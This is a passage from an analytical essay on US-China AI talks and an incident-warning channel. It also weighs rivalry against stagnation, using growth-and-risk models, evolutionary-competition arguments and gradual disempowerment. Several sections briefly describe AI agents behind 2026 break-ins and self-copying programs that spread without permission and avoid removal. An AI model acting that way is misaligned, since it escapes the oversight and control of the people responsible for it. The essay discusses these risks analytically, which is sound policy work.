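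Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained which approval would be required or said how anyone would monitor the agreement.

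| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence Dialogue, a term the White House says both leaders agreed to use | China-US AI dialogue |
| **How the talks began** | As a new dialogue set up at Trump's direction | As part of the existing trade talks |
| **Human control, November** | Humans must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not carry out major military actions by itself | AI must stay under human control, with no specific military limits |

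The difference over names probably matters least. The military agreement matters more, because Beijing has not publicly accepted the limits that Bessent described. Even if Beijing had accepted them, those limits would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, since the agents involved were not carrying out military operations and the people responsible for them had not decided to attack anyone.

United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month and proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place on the 27th, and no jointly agreed threshold for warnings or set of testing rules is publicly known to have come from it.

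### Did the accidents create the cooperation?

The timing gives some support to the view that they did. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents about two months after the worst publicly known incident, and Triolo expects it to cover break-ins like the one that had just happened. Officials who had treated loss of control as science fiction now had a real example. The channel also went beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

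But the two governments had already held talks in 2024 and May 2026, so the accidents did not create cooperation from nothing. They may have made an incident channel more urgent, or given officials who already wanted one a better argument. In May, Bessent credited American strength, rather than a shared danger, with making talks possible. Nothing published so far shows what either government would have agreed to without the Hugging Face attack.

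The evidence is stronger for the other view, that the channel does not change the rivalry. The United States tightened its chip restrictions after agreeing to the channel, and Bessent said in the CNBC interview that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Timothy Frudd (2026), writing for The Epoch Times, quotes Bessent as saying "We must stay ahead" and Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but at the Shenzhen summit he rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology. China is trying to build its own supply of advanced chips. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder.

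The two governments also say they are building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Acton criticised this kind of loose, diplomatic use of the term. Neither the dialogue nor the channel reduces what a government could gain by reaching superintelligence first.

A warning line could still prevent a war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, while both continued to build missiles. In Fearon's terms, a warning line can help when governments misjudge each other, but it does not solve the commitment problem. It is therefore a reasonable response to the crisis in RAND's game, where nobody knows who attacked, but it offers little protection from the race in *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from a decision to keep racing.

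### What to watch for

If a government used the channel to report an embarrassing failure that its rival had not yet discovered, that would be strong evidence that accidents lead to cooperation. Laws requiring companies in both countries to report incidents quickly would make this possible. The evidence would be stronger still if another accident led both governments to accept a limit they had previously refused, such as a ban on releasing certain models before a joint test. Such cooperation would be hard to explain as a continuation of talks already under way.

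Silence on the channel would prove little by itself, since there might have been nothing to report. It would be strong evidence that the channel wasn't working if investigators later found that a government had known about a serious incident affecting the other country and hadn't reported it, or if each side reported only the failures of the other's models.

The trade dispute may provide an earlier test. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. China places the AI dialogue within the trade talks, so either government could suspend it to pressure the other over tariffs or chips. If the two governments kept exchanging warnings after the truce collapsed, they would be treating AI accidents as a danger separate from their rivalry. If the warnings stopped too, the channel would look more like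 a source of leverage in the trade talks.

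## Does less rivalry bring safety or stagnation?

If the United States and China went beyond a warning channel and ended their rivalry, they would have less reason to race, but perhaps also less reason to invent. Some historians credit rivalry between states with making the modern world rich, and some economists think a world that stopped advancing would be in more danger than one that kept advancing. Others fear that unchecked competition will eventually destroy most of what people value.

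### Europe after Rome

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth began in Europe mainly because the continent stayed politically divided. After the western Roman Empire fell, nobody ruled most of Europe again, while China reunited each time it broke apart. European rulers who feared their neighbours needed money and better weapons, so they bargained with merchants and parliaments and tolerated useful inventors. People with unwelcome ideas could also go elsewhere, as Columbus did when he failed to persuade the king of Portugal and found a backer in Spain. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other Chinese ruler could resume them.

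Some cases fit poorly with the theory that political division led to industrialisation. India spent long periods divided among warring states without having an industrial revolution, and Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before its growth took off. Song China had movable type, gunpowder weapons and paper money centuries before Europe, but it also had dangerous neighbours to the north, so it can be used as evidence for or against the theory. Scheidel regards division as necessary but not sufficient. This explains most of these cases but makes the theory hard to test, because industrialisation began only once. The comparison with China also doesn't isolate the effect of military rivalry, because nobles, churches and cities shared power inside European states.

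War also destroyed much of what rivalry built. The Thirty Years' War killed millions of people in central Europe between 1618 and 1648. Europe recovered because armies with muskets could ruin a region but could not destroy a whole civilisation. Rivalry produces progress partly because some states fail and others learn from their failure. This is tolerable only if the others survive, and they might not survive a nuclear war or an escaped self-replicating system.

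A totalitarian world government might even choose to stagnate. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes Caplan, who points out that avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes would threaten the regime. Assadi also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's observation that firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay with age. A decaying world government would have no competitors to replace it, as a decaying firm does.

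### How progress could stop

Stagnation could happen without a world government. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that each advance tends to need more research than the last. The world has kept up by adding researchers, as populations grew and more people went to university. Birth rates are now below replacement level in most large economies, so the supply of researchers may eventually shrink. Rivalry wouldn't solve this, because two competing states with shrinking populations would both run short of researchers. AI that could do research might make up the shortfall, and MacAskill doesn't regard stagnation as certain.

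He thinks stagnation could last for centuries or longer and leave humanity stuck at a dangerous level of technology. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, the world would have kept burning fossil fuels with no clean alternative. A halt a few decades from now might leave the world with cheap engineered pathogens and no good defence against them.

### When standing still is the riskier course

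Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction every year. Humanity can keep only that technology, or develop a new one that carries a one-time 10% risk of extinction but might make the world safe afterwards.

| | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand still at 0.1% a year** | 90% | 0.0045% |
| **Take the 10% risk, then complete safety** | 90% | 90% |
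| **Take the 10% risk, then 0.01% a year** | 89% | 33% |
| **Take the 10% risk, then still 0.1% a year** | 81% | 0.0041% |
| **Stand still, but cut the risk to 0.001% a year** | 99.9% | 90% |

If humanity stood still for 10,000 years, it would almost certainly die out, because even a small yearly risk adds up. Taking the 10% risk of the new technology is far better if safety follows and slightly worse if it doesn't. Even a small chance of lasting safety is valuable over such a long period. If the technology had only a one in ten chance of leading to complete safety, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 9%, roughly 2,000 times its chance if it stood still.

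Over a single century, though, the first two options are about equal, so a government that plans for its citizens' grandchildren has little reason to gamble. The last row also shows that stagnation can be safe if today's risk is low enough. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggests that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high.

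Delay is also much less harmful than permanent stagnation. Waiting 50 years with a 0.1% annual risk of extinction carries about a 5% chance of extinction overall. The wait is worthwhile if the extra time reduces the risk from the new technology from 10% to less than about 5.4%.

### Can growth pay for safety?

Aschenbrenner argued for racing to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness*. He and the economist Philip Trammell have also studied whether safety would follow. Their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), distinguishes state risk, which comes from existing technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology.

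If all risk is state risk, faster progress can't make extinction more likely in the long run, because the world passes through the same dangerous levels of technology but spends less time at each. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation also makes it certain, because it holds the risk at its current level for ever. A world that repeated the century since 1924 over and over would face the same nuclear standoffs each time, and one would eventually end in catastrophe.

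The second part of the model gives a reason to expect the risk to fall. A planner divides what society could produce between consumption and safety. Better technology raises both output and danger. With the values used in the simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if society spends nothing on safety. But if society keeps consumption the same and spends the whole gain on safety, the risk halves. People with little prefer to consume, but as they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

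In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% around 2050, and eventually halves about every 170 years. Humanity's chance of permanently avoiding catastrophe is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

This result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). Doubling people's consumption halves the value to them of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. In their model, catastrophe is certain if γ is 1 or less, because safety spending never grows fast enough.

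The model also assumes a single planner who balances consumption and safety sensibly. A commenter in a 2019 forum thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that fear of conquest can make states spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their result. Their model therefore supports growth under good policy, but it gives no reason to think rivalry is a safe way to get growth.

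Faster growth is less effective at reducing transition risk. If danger comes only from new technology, complete stagnation is safest. If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, speed makes no difference. According to a passage from a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

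Suppose safety is 100 technical steps away, and existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year. Taking one step a year adds another 0.1% a year, and each doubling of the pace quadruples this added risk.

| Pace | Time needed | Yearly risk | Total risk on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half a step a year** | 200 years | 0.125% | 22% |
| **One step a year** | 100 years | 0.2% | 18% |
| **Two steps a year** | 50 years | 0.5% | 22% |
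| **Ten steps a year** | 10 years | 10.1% | About 65% |

The safest pace is somewhere between zero and the fastest possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, similarly conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Nobody knows what that rate is, but an intelligence explosion that packed a century of progress into a decade would resemble the bottom row much more than ordinary growth does.

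### How much risk would growth be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits of AI. In his model, successful AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, and failure kills everyone at once. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

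| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ just above 1** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth little risk, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. More risk is worth accepting if AI also lengthens lives, since someone who would otherwise die of cancer may accept a substantial chance of dying because of AI. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

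That reasoning treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, because extinction also ends everything that might have come later. His model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

Jones's model assumes that a world without AI has no extinction risk. If existing technology carried a risk of 0.1% a year and successful AI removed it, the acceptable risk from AI under his formula, with 10% growth and γ at 2, would rise from 4.9% to about 9.6%. The case for accepting the risk from AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI would remove other dangers, which is the same uncertainty as in the 10,000-year example.

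Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much it is worth spending to make AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, even though he gave no weight to future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. He leaves competition between AI developers as an open question, although it may be the main reason they would spend less than the best level.

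### Futures that nobody chose

Competition could also eliminate much of what people value without causing extinction. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined beings that could copy and redesign their own minds. Those that gave up friendship, play and anything else that wasn't economically useful might outcompete the rest. They might also hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until a highly productive economy contained nobody who was conscious. Bostrom didn't claim this would happen. People may enjoy art and humour partly because displays of talent helped their ancestors win mates and allies, and such displays might stay useful. But he thought that if evolution did start to eliminate what people value, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could reliably control it.

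In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson described a similar process in space. Suppose some settlers stop to enjoy each new star system, while others turn everything they find into more ships. The second group will usually reach the next system first. In time, the settlers at the frontier will be those who use everything they have to spread, even if hardly anyone who left Earth wanted to live that way.

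Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease, but groups that kept hunting and gathering lost their land.

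Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defences so strong that a community can ignore its competitors. The sea protected some Andaman Islanders in this last way for a long time. If all three are missing, Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could choose its future. If there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that strong coordination would then be missing too, and a 50% chance that strong enough defences would also be missing in that case, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15%, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of AI.

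Assadi argues that technology has been changing too quickly for any one way of life to drive out the others, but that competition would have time to do so if progress stopped. This is how he explains why many countries survive despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. Rivalry and stagnation can therefore occur together, and the combination might be worse than either alone.

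### How copying speeds up selection

Self-replicating systems would make this kind of selection much faster. Suppose two kinds of replicator compete, and the slower kind takes 10% longer to double. If the faster kind starts as one in a thousand of the total, it must double about 20 more times than the slower kind to reach 999 in a thousand. If they double every 25 and 27.5 years, about as fast as a growing human population might, this takes about 5,500 years. If they are programs that double every day and every 1.1 days, it takes about seven months.

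Neither population could keep doubling for that long, but a shortage of computers wouldn't remove the faster program's advantage, because it would be more likely to take each machine that became free. Exact copying, which could help an institution lock in its goals, wouldn't remove the advantage either, because selection can act on existing differences between designs.

Today companies decide which AI systems to copy, so selection favours systems that customers will pay for. Customers also pay for products that are merely hard to stop using, but this selection still partly reflects what people want. A program that copied itself without permission would need only computing power and a way to avoid removal. Selection among such programs would favour those that used as few resources as possible on anything else, including serving people.

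### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions have served people partly because institutions needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, voters may keep their formal rights but lose some of the leverage they get from being able to withhold their labor and money.

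Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't. A government that insists on human decisions may fall behind a rival that lets AI systems decide faster. Each choice can be sensible for whoever makes it, so nobody has to intend the overall result. Governments that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many depend little on taxing their citizens and are less accountable to them, though Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, shows that this isn't inevitable.

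*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts like these assume AI keeps advancing without interruption as people lose influence. People might instead notice the change and react while they still had the power to do so. Voters could, for example, tax AI companies or require human officials for certain decisions. But a country that did this alone might fall behind its competitors, and Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination as well as regulation at home. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking whether people could still keep or recover meaningful control as their dependence on AI grows. A practical sign of trouble would be an essential service that nobody could run, replace or challenge without the AI system that controls it.

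### Three different choices

Arguments about rivalry and stagnation often merge three choices: slowing one technology, ending military rivalry and ending all competition.

Slowing one technology need not bring stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study speeding or slowing all technology together, but they say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace. The world would lose very little by not creating mirror bacteria. Advanced AI is a harder case because it might speed up medicine and much other research, so a long delay could result in many more deaths. If governments could distinguish the most dangerous AI systems from the rest, temporarily limiting only those systems would preserve more of these benefits than halting all AI.

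If military rivalry ended, companies, universities and cultures could still compete. France and Germany stopped preparing to fight each other after 1945, and their economies grew quickly for almost three decades. They still faced a Soviet threat, though, so their growth is only limited evidence that economies can do well without military rivalry. Military rivalry has also led governments to fund research that proved useful in peacetime, including early work on the internet. Governments could pay for similar research without an enemy, but they might find it harder to persuade taxpayers. Peace would remove the fear of conquest as a reason to build dangerous AI, but it wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment, because companies would still gain by replacing people with AI.

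Of the available choices, ending all competition most clearly risks stagnation, and it would probably need a world authority strong enough to become a lasting tyranny. But preventing an evolutionary future doesn't require ending all competition. Assadi distinguishes competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections and markets, from competition that emerges without anyone choosing it. For example, states could agree that no AI system may copy itself without human permission and still let companies compete on price and quality.

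Enforcing even a narrow rule like this might be difficult. Assadi discusses a proposal for rivals to jointly build machines that would enforce their treaties, but each rival would have to trust software that its adversaries had helped to write. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to hide a flaw in software for checking nuclear warheads before they are dismantled. The winning program looked harmless, but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.
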